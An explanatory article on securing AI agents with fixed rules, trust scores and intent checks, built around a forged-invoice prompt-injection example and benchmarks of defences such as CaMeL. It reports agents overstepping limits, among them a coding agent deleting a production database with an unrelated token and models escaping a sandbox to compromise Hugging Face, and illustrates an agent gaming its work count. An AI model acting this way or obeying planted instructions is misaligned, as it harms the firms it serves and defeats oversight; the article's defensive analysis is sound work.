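# Judging AI agents by inferred intent: dynamic trust scores in enterprise security

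## Access rules, trust scores and AI agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or send what. For most of its history, it has used rules written in advance. A trust score, by contrast, is a number, updated while a person or program is at work, that indicates how far a company should rely on the next action. Companies now let AI systems read mail, change records and move money, and security researchers have proposed scoring those systems too, based partly on an estimate of what each system is trying to do.

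An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is one request to an outside system, such as a request to read a file or send a payment. Suppose a company has handed its accounts-payable work to an agent. The agent reads the emails that suppliers send to a shared mailbox, matches each invoice against a purchase order, and prepares a payment for the next payment run. On an ordinary day it handles 60 invoices, most of them under €5,000. (All figures about this company are illustrative.) Each invoice takes about four tool calls, to open the message, read the attachment, look up the order, and prepare the payment.

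An email arrives with an invoice for a real order. Below the total is a line, written for whatever software processes the invoice, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the money must go to a new account. A careful clerk would phone the supplier, but a language model takes in its operator's instructions and the supplier's text as one stream of words, and it may act on the line as if the company had written it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction and follows it. If that happens, the agent makes the same four tool calls it makes for any other invoice, all within its permissions, and the payment goes to a thief.

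### Roles and attributes

*A Survey of Access Control Models* (2009), a working draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins with the access control list, which is attached to a file and names who may do what with it. These lists work well on one machine but badly in a large firm, where somebody has to keep thousands of them correct. Role-based access control attaches the permissions to a job instead. An accountant, for example, belongs to the "employees" group, which gives access to whatever every employee needs, and the "accounting" group, which gives access to the spreadsheets and financial reports. An administrator sets the permissions for a role once, and they apply to everyone in it.

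Roles are coarse, though. NIST gives the example of a company with offices in Colorado and New York, each running its own SharePoint installation. The company may not want the Colorado administrator to run the New York system, but a single "SharePoint administrator" role covers both, so the company has to split the role by location and perhaps divide it further.

Attribute-based access control avoids the splitting by basing decisions on characteristics of the requester, the resource and the surroundings. In the survey's example, anyone administering a critical router in New York must have the IT department's division code, the title of senior network engineer and a New York location, and the system refuses the request if any of these doesn't match. The system needs no prior record of the requester, which suits a firm where people often join and leave. However, departments have to keep their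 attributes accurate and agree on what they mean.

The accounts-payable agent could have a clerk's role, with permission to read the mailbox and prepare payments. Attribute rules could limit these to payments under €10,000, made to existing suppliers during office hours. These are all fixed rules, meaning permissions or prohibitions written in advance that produce the same result whatever the agent is trying to do. An attribute rule may allow a payment at noon and block it at midnight, but it treats two payments with the same attributes the same way. The forged invoice is for €4,200, carries a known supplier's name and arrives on a Tuesday morning, so the rules allow the payment.

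### Zero trust and the trust algorithm

Older corporate networks did most of their checking at the edge, so anyone who got past the login, including an intruder, could move around inside with few further checks. NIST's guidance, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), illustrates this weakness with an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. A zero trust policy shrinks that area as far as possible, ideally to a single resource. The system does not trust a request just because it comes from the company network, does not treat access to one resource as access to another, and keeps reassessing trust while the work goes on.

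The architecture separates the decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the enforcement point, which carries out the decision. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which signals the enforcement points to open or close the connection. For the accounts-payable agent, an enforcement point would sit in front of the payment system and hold each tool call until it received a decision. This separation lets a company replace the method of deciding without moving the enforcement point.

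Rose and colleagues call the decision method the trust algorithm. Its inputs are the request, records about the requester and the state of the requesting machine, the resource owners' requirements, and reports of current threats. The designer then makes two choices.

One way to distinguish access algorithms is by whether they use criteria or a score. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm gives each source of data a value and a weight, combines them into a confidence level, and compares the result with a threshold for that resource. If a request falls short of the threshold, the system may still let the requester read a file but not change it.

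The other choice is whether to judge each request alone or together with the requester's recent history. Judging each request alone is faster, but it can miss an attack that stays inside the requester's permitted role. In an example from Rose and colleagues, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100. No single request looks wrong, so only a system that tracks earlier requests can raise an alert. In another of their examples, an accountant tries to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar location, and the system could require stronger proof of identity.

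The choices combine freely, as these illustrative settings for the accounts-payable agent show:

| | Each payment request alone | Payment requests with their history |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Allow if the supplier is known, the amount is under €10,000 and the office is open | Allow on the same conditions, provided that the agent has prepared fewer than 80 payments today |
| Score | Login, machine and amount give 0.82 against a threshold of 0.70: allow | A burst of 30 payments in ten minutes pulls the 0.82 down to 0.55: refuse |

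Rose and colleagues favour the bottom right-hand corner where the company's infrastructure can support it, because a score adapts faster than administrators can rewrite rules. They warn that if the weights are badly set, the system will refuse legitimate work at first, so a deployment begins with a period of tuning. They also warn that people find the system hard to use when they have to prove their identity repeatedly for routine tasks.

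They also hold that history helps against an attacker who stays close to the normal pattern of requests. Their examples do not support this, since both alerts go off because somebody departs from it. An attacker who altered one account number among 60 ordinary payments would change neither the volume nor the hour.

### Scores before agents

The idea of granting access based on a running estimate of risk is about twenty years old, and it grew out of nearly the opposite worry, that rules were refusing too much. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, an undated concept paper on information sharing in US defence, starts with commanders in the field who share classified material under poor security conditions because withholding it would do more harm. The computer systems of the time didn't allow for that judgement and refused anyone who lacked either a clearance or a need to know.

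*Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (McGraw, 2009), a National Security Agency paper from September 2009, proposed weighing security risk against operational need, meaning the degree to which a mission depends on sharing the information. The basic question was whether accomplishing the mission matters more than preserving the controls on information. The system first estimates the risk from the people, the machines and their surroundings, and compares it with the level that policy accepts for that information. If the risk is acceptable, the system may still check that the requester needs the information. If the risk is too high, the system checks whether policy lets need override risk and, if so, whether this need is great enough. For example, troops under heavy fire might get a document that they would not get in barracks. The system stores each decision and the reasons for it, for use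 in later decisions. The paper expected full implementation in "the 2016 and beyond timeframe".

A group from IBM and the US Department of Defense had by then put arithmetic behind the idea. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, defined the risk of an access as an expected loss:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

If the invented company estimated that one in 2,000 payments of a certain type was fraudulent, and each fraud cost €4,000, the risk of allowing one such payment would be €2. Cheng and colleagues divide the risk scale into three bands. The system allows requests below a "soft boundary", refuses those above a "hard boundary", and allows those in between with precautions, such as closer auditing or running the software in an isolated environment.

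It can also count the excess risk against the user's line of risk credit, which would work much like a credit card limit. The organisation would raise or lower each employee's limit according to what they achieved with the risks they took. Cheng and colleagues found a related idea, tradable tokens, in a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Each token represented the risk of letting an average holder of a Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day.

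The weak point is the probability of misuse, which Cheng and colleagues concede nobody can derive accurately. They suggest ranking accesses by how likely misuse seems, then assigning probabilities that rise with the rank. They defend this guesswork by saying that every access policy, even one that looks like a firm rule, is a guess about the future. They add that most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances, so checking who someone is has never been enough to know what that person will do.

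NIST's 2009 survey called building such a system daunting. It would need compatible data from many sources, reliable information about users and machines, and policies precise enough for software to apply. The survey judged both behavioural analysis and machine learning too immature for the job, but that judgment was about the techniques of 2009 and needs to be tested again. Better models do not settle another question the survey raised, which is who would be accountable for a breach after an automated system had granted the access.

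In a separate line of research, *Automated Trust Negotiation*, by Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, considered two programs that have no prior relationship and hold credentials too sensitive to show to just anyone. *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation*, by Yu, Winslett and Seamons, describes the resulting exchange. Each side has policies that state which credentials the other must disclose before it gets a service or sees a credential in return. A buyer's program might show its bank reference only after the seller's program has shown a trading licence. Trust of this kind is established by meeting criteria step by step, without a numerical score, and the word "trust" in a product description may mean no more than that.

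### Why agents strain fixed rules

A conventional invoice program with access to a mailbox does one thing with it, and a reviewer can find out what by reading the code. An agent plans as it works, based on whatever text it is reading. *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a permission to read email. An agent can use it to summarise meeting notes, or to collect password-reset links, which would let an attacker take over the owner's other accounts. Both tasks need the same permission to the same mailbox, so a fixed rule on reading email allows both or forbids both.

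Shi and colleagues call the underlying fault a trust-authorization mismatch. A company fixes an agent's permissions when the agent logs in, but how far the agent deserves them changes with what it has just read and what it plans to do. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction, or has its facts wrong, keeps all the access it had before. They divide an agent's work into forming beliefs, forming intentions and getting permission, and they trace attacks as different as prompt injection and tool poisoning to this mismatch. Most of the defences in their survey address beliefs and intentions, and they find the permission stage neglected. They support the diagnosis with a proof that no checker can establish in advance, for every possible agent, that it will stay within safe limits. They propose permitting an action only when trust exceeds the action's risk by a set margin.

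The description is sound, but the problem is less specific to agents than Shi and colleagues make it seem. A personnel officer can also misuse a permission she holds for good reasons, as did the leakers with security clearances whom Cheng and colleagues mention. Agents add a new route to misuse, because someone outside the company can redirect an agent mid-task by sending it an email, without bribing anyone or stealing a password. The diagnosis also leaves open whether anyone can measure an agent's trustworthiness well enough to base permissions on it. If the measurement is bad, permissions that change with it might work worse than fixed ones.

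### Three separate changes

"Dynamic trust" can refer to three changes to an access system: checking more often, using a score instead of criteria, and judging intent instead of identity. A company can adopt any of them without the others, and each affects the accounts-payable agent differently.

The company could apply its criteria at every tool call instead of once at login. That would help if, after login, the finance department suspended a supplier or the security team found that someone had stolen the agent's credentials. It would not stop the forged invoice, which meets the criteria no matter how often the system checks.

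When a company replaces criteria with a score, strong evidence on one point can make up for weak evidence on another. This is useful when an honest request looks slightly odd, but dangerous when a familiar machine and a clean record outweigh the one fact that matters. A score doesn't have to involve frequent checks or history. A company could compute one each morning and use it all day, and Rose and colleagues point out that an algorithm can give every requester a confidence level and still treat each request on its own.

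Judging intent means estimating, from evidence, the goal that an action serves, whereas an identity check establishes which agent is asking and whether its credentials are valid. A company can judge intent without a score or continuous checks. For example, a finance manager does so by comparing the email with the prepared payment, asking why the account number has changed, and approving or rejecting the payment. None of the inputs that Rose and colleagues list for the trust algorithm describes the purpose of a request, although past behaviour may hint at it. Operational need, in the defence paper, comes closer to describing purpose, but the system was to establish it from the requester's unit, location or rank, or from a supervisor's word, and none of these changes when an email redirects an agent.

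A well-intentioned action can also be unsafe. Shi and colleagues reconstruct a December 2025 incident involving the Doubao AI phone, which has an agent built into its system software. Owners asked the agent to grab tickets and flash-sale goods. The agent simulated taps on the screen, one every 50 milliseconds in the reconstruction, and services such as WeChat and Alipay mistook the owners for bots and froze their accounts. The request was honest and the agent was carrying it out, so judging the agent by its intent would have given little reason to stop it. A simple limit on its tapping rate would have prevented the freezes.

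A fixed rule would stop the forged invoice too, by allowing payments only to bank accounts already on file. It would require no estimate of what the agent was trying to do, but every supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait for a person to confirm the new account.

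## Deciding which actions keep a fixed limit

Before scoring anything, a security team has to decide which of the agent's actions to limit by fixed rules, whatever the score. Shi and colleagues argue that static permissions cannot govern agents at all, and they support this with a proof from the theory of computation. If they were right, the team could skip this decision and put all its effort into the score.

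### What the proof rules out

Shi and colleagues prove that no checker can tell for every agent, before it runs, whether it will stay within a list of permitted actions on every possible input. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in all cases.

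A perfect checker cannot exist, because it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. For any program, someone could instruct an agent to ignore everything it reads, run the program step by step, and delete the machine's root directory if and only if the program stops. The list forbids that deletion, so the agent is unsafe exactly when the program stops. Checking the agent would therefore determine whether the program stops. The argument needs agents that can carry out any computation, and Shi and colleagues cite research indicating that agents with external memory and repeated tool use can do so.

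The proof is valid, but it rules out less than they claim. A checker could still be right about many agents and answer "unknown" about the rest. The proof also assumes that the agent can run forever. A company can cap its agent's running time on each invoice, though nobody could then test the agent on every email a supplier might send. The same result holds for ordinary software. No checker can decide in advance whether an arbitrary payroll program will delete a directory, yet operating systems have confined such programs for decades by checking each request as it arrives.

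The proof is about predicting what an agent will do. An enforcement point that refuses every request to delete the root directory would stop the agent in the proof even if no one knew whether the program halts.

Shi and colleagues have a looser argument against checks of this kind, which is that a check on the current step misses what comes next. Listing the files in a directory is harmless, but it may be preparation for deleting them, and predicting the whole sequence runs into the halting problem again. However, the agent still has to request the deletion, and the enforcement point can refuse it then. The argument is stronger when no single request does the harm. The accounts-payable agent, whose limit is €10,000, could split a €30,000 payment into four of €7,500. A fixed limit on the running total for each supplier would catch that.

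An enforcement point cannot tell a proper use of an allowed call from an improper one, such as the payment on the forged invoice, and refusing all payments of that kind would stop the accounts department from doing its work. Shi and colleagues add that no filter can decide, for every possible text, whether the text will divert an agent from its purpose. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial question about what a program does. The same limit applies to the trust score they propose, which depends partly on answering the same question. The theorem rules out a perfect filter and a perfect score, but leaves open whether either can be right often enough to be useful.

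### An enforcement point that the agent cannot avoid

In security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every request a program makes. No request may bypass it, the program must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify.

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, apply the idea to agents. They argue that valid credentials do not make a request safe, so in their design an agent submits a proposal instead of a command. Several independent evaluators examine the proposal, including one that considers how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. If they approve, the system issues a temporary credential for that action on that resource. For example, an agent approved to shut down a server gets short-lived authority over that server alone, perhaps on condition that the system checks the server's traffic again first.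 He and Yu acknowledge that the design depends on the agent having no other way to reach the server.

That assumption did not hold at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live copy that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, it found a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request. Nine seconds later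 the volume was gone, along with the backups stored in it. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so Railway's system treated the request like one from any script. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that people could undo them, but the interface the agent used had no delay. Railway has since extended the delay to all deletions and recovered the data. Crane has confirmed the recovery, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

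Crane says every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there.

Nobody attacked PocketOS, and as far as anyone can tell the agent was trying to finish its task. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and it listed the instructions it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless asked. Its explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since a language model can write a plausible explanation whatever the cause. The instructions were only text in the model's prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

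Checking whether the agent meant well would probably not have stopped the deletion, though checking whether deleting a volume fitted the task might have. Requiring a person to confirm every deletion of live data would have stopped it without any estimate of intent, provided that Railway, which had to receive the request, enforced the rule itself.

For the accounts-payable agent, too, the payment system itself should enforce the limits, and the agent should have no access to credentials that get around them. It also helps to give the agent a payment tool with separate fields for payee and amount instead of a web browser, because a rule about payments is hard to apply to clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at a given position might log in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen.

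### Rating the damage an action could do

To decide which actions need a person, the team can rate each one's action risk, meaning how much damage it could do, regardless of how trustworthy the agent seems. Shi and colleagues rate three things: the sensitivity of the data, how hard the action is to undo, and its reach, meaning how far the damage could spread. They then take the highest:

action risk = max(data sensitivity, irreversibility, reach)

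This differs from the expected loss that Cheng and colleagues calculated because it leaves out the probability of damage. The system accounts for probability only when it compares the risk with the agent's trustworthiness.

The invented company might rate eight of its agent's actions from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe). It always allows actions rated 1 or 2, judges those rated 3 case by case, and requires a person for anything rated 4 or 5. All the ratings are illustrative.

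| Action | Data sensitivity | Irreversibility | Reach | Action risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Always allowed |
| Read a message in the supplier mailbox | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Always allowed |
| Open a supplier's full payment history | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Judged |
| Email a supplier about an invoice | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Judged |
| Prepare a payment of up to €10,000 to an account on file | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Judged |
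| Prepare a payment to an account not on file | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Person required |
| Change a supplier's stored bank account | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Person required |
| Delete payment records | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Person required |

Both kinds of payment involve similar data and sums, but a known supplier will usually refund a mistaken payment and a thief won't. If the company averaged the three ratings, the payment to an unknown account would score 3, and the company would judge it along with the routine ones. Using the highest rating instead prevents low ratings from offsetting a severe one.

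The ratings still need judgement. Shi and colleagues give sending an email the highest rating for irreversibility, because nobody can take it back. If the company followed them, every question to a supplier would need a person's approval. The table gives emails a 3 because a second email can correct most mistakes in the first. Reading a message gets a low rating because the reading itself damages nothing. But the message may contain a planted instruction, which may change how far the company should trust the agent's next action.

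A company can also lower an action's rating by changing the system around it. Railway did this when it delayed all deletions by 48 hours. The invented company could hold the first payment to any new account for two days, which would help if somebody used the time to phone the supplier.

A trust score can block dangerous actions, but a written rule is harder to remove by accident. In the scheme that Shi and colleagues propose, trust divided by risk must reach a threshold, which is 1.2 in their reconstruction of the Doubao phone incident. Trust is at most 1, so even a perfectly trusted agent could not take an action with a risk above 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. This limit is easy to miss in the formula, and somebody who lowered the threshold to 1.0 to reduce refusals would remove it entirely, perhaps without noticing. A written rule that payments to new accounts need a person's approval would still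 apply.

Rules like this take little staff time when the actions they cover are rare. If one invoice in 200 involves a new bank account, a clerk who handles 60 invoices a day makes about three phone calls every two working weeks. Approving every payment by hand would mean 60 decisions a day, and He and Yu warn that human approval of every action becomes a bottleneck.

### Fixing the steps before the agent reads anything

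An alternative approach fixes the agent's steps from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an outsider might have written. This would leave much less to judge with a trust score. The plan then works like a very strict declared purpose, an advance statement of what the agent is meant to do.

The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, but cannot give instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records and allows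 or refuses the call.

In the accounts-payable case, the program might extract the invoice number, amount and account number from each message, look up the order, and prepare a payment if the amounts match. The line in the forged invoice could not add a step to this program. It could still supply the thief's account number, because the second model reads whatever account number is on the page. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL relies on its policies to do so. A policy could refuse any payment whose account number came from an email. But this is close to the rule that payments may go only to accounts on file, and it causes the same problem when a supplier really does change banks.

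*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants injections in the material they read. Earlier tests mostly used a fixed set of injections, but *AutoDojo* had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, using only information about which attempts had succeeded. The rewritten injections got past several defences that had looked sound. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed injection but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. With CaMeL, at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded on any of the five models tested, and none succeeded in the banking tasks.

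Agents using CaMeL completed between 26% and 53% of their tasks when nobody was attacking them, against 63% to 90% for the same models without a defence. This is much worse than some descriptions of CaMeL suggest. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL keeps task performance comparable, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in performance as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at writing code. Ma and colleagues used some small models, which may have lowered the results because CaMeL needs a model that can write a good plan. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 90% of the tasks undefended and 39% with CaMeL, so generally weak models can't be the whole explanation.

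Newer models also resist more injections on their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence followed only 1.8% of the rewritten injections. CaMeL cut this to 0.5%, but task completion fell from 70% to 40%. The reduction can still be worthwhile because an attacker can send more than one email. If each email had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 100 of them would give the attacker about an 84% chance of getting at least one through. At 0.5%, the chance would be about 39%. For payments, a fixed rule that blocks the last step is worth having at either rate.

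### Work that is hard to plan in advance

The usual reply to CaMeL is that people use agents for work they can't specify. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves open. A request to change an address to a stated new one leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action, but the amount and payee come from the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever wrote the list choose even the actions. Ma and colleagues argue that typical use leaves at least some details open.

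The same team tried several defences on tasks from *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended work. They report no AgentDyn result for CaMeL, but they do report results for three designs that also limit what the agent may do. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls with a policy that it updates as the work goes on. DRIFT derives a plan from the user's request and adds a model that looks for conflicting instructions. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with attack figures for the rewritten injections:

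| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 52.4% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 18.3% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 43.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Progent and DRIFT support the objection. Both become nearly useless on open-ended work. Some of their security comes from doing less, because on many of the vaguest tasks they permit only actions that read information. ROPE is evidence against the objection, since it blocks nearly all the attacks and loses little usefulness on either benchmark. It controls where sensitive values may come from but leaves the order of steps more open. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share some researchers, so a test by another team would be useful. *AgentDyn* also has limits, including attacks that its designers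 consider weak against the latest models.

Foerster and colleagues tried to make the fixed plan work for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next step normally depends on what has just appeared. In their version of CaMeL, the planning model writes a program with branches for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Each plan has about 41 tool calls, compared with five for an AgentDojo task, and roughly half of its steps never run. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without restrictions, it completed 31 at the first attempt with a fixed plan. It completed 62 if one success in five attempts counted, which may be acceptable for changing a font but not for paying a supplier.

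They also found a weakness in the branches. An attacker who cannot add a step may still be able to choose among the steps already in the plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it. The accounts-payable plan would have the same problem if it included the step "if the supplier has changed banks, update the account", because a thief would only have to send an email saying that the supplier had changed banks.

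A fixed plan suits most of the agent's work because the steps are the same for every invoice. Perhaps 50 of the day's 60 invoices would go through this way. The rest might involve a message from a supplier who wants an old credit note set against two invoices and disputes the delivery on a third. Under a fixed plan, the agent could only pass that message to a clerk. A system that judged each call could let the agent deal with some of these cases, within the €10,000 limit and using accounts on file, if the company could reliably tell whether each call served the work it had given the agent.

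## Stating what the agent is meant to do

Some calls within the fixed limits still have to be judged one at a time, such as a payment of up to €10,000 to an account on file. Judging whether such a call serves the agent's work requires some statement of what that work is. Security companies and researchers call this "intent", but they use the word for at least four things: what the user wanted, what the company deployed the agent for, the plan the agent announces, and the goal its actions serve.

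### Four things called intent

Any two of these can come apart, as these invented cases from the accounts-payable department show:

| Pair | How they come apart |
|---|---|
| User's wish and company's purpose | A clerk asks the agent to pay her travel expenses. The company deployed it to pay suppliers. |
| User's wish and announced plan | A clerk asks the agent to "clear" a duplicate invoice, meaning delete it. The agent announces that it will pay it. |
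| User's wish and goal served | A clerk wants an invoice paid after the warehouse has checked the goods. The agent pays at once to get a 2% discount. |
| Company's purpose and announced plan | The agent announces that it will ask every supplier for new bank details. Nobody deployed it to do that. |
| Company's purpose and goal served | The agent marks disputed invoices as settled, which raises its count of finished work but leaves the disputes open. |
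| Announced plan and goal served | The agent announces that it will match an invoice and prepare a payment. It does so, using the thief's account number. |

In the last case, comparing the agent's actions with its plan would reveal nothing wrong.

Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026) divide intent differently in *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, a Microsoft research report. They distinguish the intent of the user, the developer, the role and the organisation. The developer's intent is what the agent was built to do, and the role is its job in a particular company. When these intents conflict, the organisation's policies come first, then the role, the developer's design and the user's request. Under this ranking, the agent should refuse the clerk's travel expenses or pass them to a person. If a request is allowed but unclear, like the one to "clear" an invoice, they want the agent to ask. The ranking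 doesn't include suppliers, which seems right for this agent because a supplier's email is material for it to process and has no authority over it.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, has similar layers but adds one for the course of action the agent chose. It defines agentic intent as the relationship over time between that course of action, the assigned objective and the constraints. This definition lets analysts study intent from records without claiming anything about what goes on inside the model.

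### Following the task and serving the goal

Forrester also advises security teams to separate adherence to the task from adherence to the goal. For the accounts-payable agent, the task is to read the invoice, match it and prepare the payment, and the goal is for the company to pay the right amount to the right firm. An agent that pays the forged invoice follows the task but fails the goal. An agent can also meet the goal while departing from the task. Suppose a supplier correctly bills €5,150 against an order that somebody entered as €5,000. If the agent edits the order to match the invoice, the company pays the supplier correctly, but editing orders isn't part of the agent's task.

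An agent can also pursue its goal by breaking into somebody else's systems. Forrester cites an OpenAI evaluation in which models searching for answers to a benchmark escaped a restricted environment, reached the internet and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Forrester's view, the models were trying to satisfy their objective and had no separate aim of hacking a company. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the authority the user gave it. A declared purpose therefore needs to state the limits of the work as well as its aim.

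### Comparing actions with an announced plan

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* is an open-source package that checks an agent's tool calls against a company's policy before they run. One of its features compares what an agent does with what it said it would do. Microsoft's *Tutorial 48* demonstrates this with a payment agent.

The agent first declares the actions it plans to take, which in the demonstration are reading a balance and transferring up to 1,000. The declaration also states what happens if the agent departs from the plan, and it expires after five minutes. A person or a program must then approve it. As the agent works, the toolkit checks each action against the plan. In the demonstration, the agent reads the balance as planned, then tries to delete an account, which is not in the plan.

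What happens next depends on the chosen response:

| Response | Unplanned action | Further consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Soft block (the default) | Goes ahead | The trust score drops, the toolkit records the departure and an alert goes out |
| Hard block | Refused | None specified |
| Re-declare | Refused | The agent must submit a new declaration |

Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, lists a log-only response instead of the re-declare response. He created the toolkit, so a security team should check which responses its own version supports. He also warns that the post's code samples are illustrations and not ready for production.

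"Soft block" is a misleading name because the action still goes through. In the demonstration, the agent deletes the account and loses 50 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The lower score may restrict what the agent does later, but it doesn't restore the account. The default is therefore reasonable for actions a company can easily undo, but not for deletions.

When the agent finishes, the toolkit reports which actions were planned, executed, unplanned and missed. Here the report shows the unplanned deletion and the transfer that the agent never made. But it lists the final state as "completed", so a manager who looked only at that field would miss the deletion.

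The toolkit applies the fixed rules in the company's policy before it checks the declaration, so a rule against deletions would have stopped the agent regardless of the response setting. It checks the declaration only if the request includes a declaration's identifier. A company that relied on this check would have to make its enforcement point refuse requests without that identifier.

If the accounts-payable agent declared that it would read a message, look up an order and prepare a payment of up to €10,000, the toolkit would detect the agent exporting the supplier list in response to an email, but it would miss the forged invoice because that leads to exactly the calls in the plan.

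### Who writes the statement

An agent that writes its plan after reading the mailbox may already be following a planted instruction. Sinha and Zaharia's *Permission isn't purpose* describes how Databricks's Omnigent software deals with this by requiring a person to approve any statement of purpose the agent drafts. Otherwise, an injection could cause the model to declare a very broad purpose. For agents that work without a user present, the owner fixes the purpose in advance and the agent can't change it.

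Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate this with an agent that checks the quality of data in a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. The agent can also grant people access to tables, which it needs to do for other jobs. Someone has planted a note in the table, disguised as part of an audit, asking the agent to give an outside address access. Without a declared purpose, the agent grants the access and records it as routine audit work. With a declared purpose, the software lets the agent read the table, asks a person about the dashboard update and refuses the grant. This is a vendor's demonstration of a single attack. Sinha and Zaharia also acknowledge that the purpose limits which actions run, but not what data passes through the allowed ones. The forged invoice exploits that gap, as it would under a fixed plan.

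*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a system called IntentCap to close part of this gap. IntentCap builds short-lived permissions from the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions and the running environment. Each source can control only certain fields, so text extracted from a document need not have the same power as the user's request to choose a destination. A language model drafts the permission, and ordinary code checks it before any action takes effect. For the account number on a payment, this could amount to the rule that allows only accounts on file.

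*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that the person instructing an agent may know nothing about security, and suggests either inferring a policy from the request or having administrators write one. Inference makes sense for an assistant whose requests vary widely. But accounts-payable work is repetitive, so the finance and security teams can write one statement and reuse it.

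In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Sato proposes that the agent declare before each step what it believes it is doing, why, and how confident it is. The system would store the declaration in a tamper-evident log before the action ran. This would help investigators after a fraud but might do little to prevent one, because an agent deceived by the forged invoice could declare, with high confidence, that it was paying a supplier at its new bank.

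### What a signed declaration proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a text and that nobody has altered it since. Mastercard and Google used signatures in Verifiable Intent, a standard for purchases by AI agents that they released in March 2026. Normally a card payment carries no record of what the customer told an agent to buy, so a merchant or bank can't check whether the agent went beyond its instructions.

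Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), which is a draft specification, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. The record of that purchase has three signed layers:

- The credential provider signs a credential that links the customer to a key on the customer's device. It lasts about a year.
- The customer's device signs the limits on the purchase and names the agent's key. This lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
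- The agent signs the final purchase in two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant. Matching codes tie both to the same basket, and they last about five minutes.

If the customer is present and approves the exact basket, the agent only relays the approval. The third layer is then unnecessary, and the customer's signature is valid for about 15 minutes.

Software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant when the payment is made. A separate IETF draft lists other limits in the standard, including budgets and rules for recurring payments. The standard includes product name, brand, colour and size only for information. A $280 racket in the wrong size, from the right shop, could therefore pass the checks on amount, payee and merchant.

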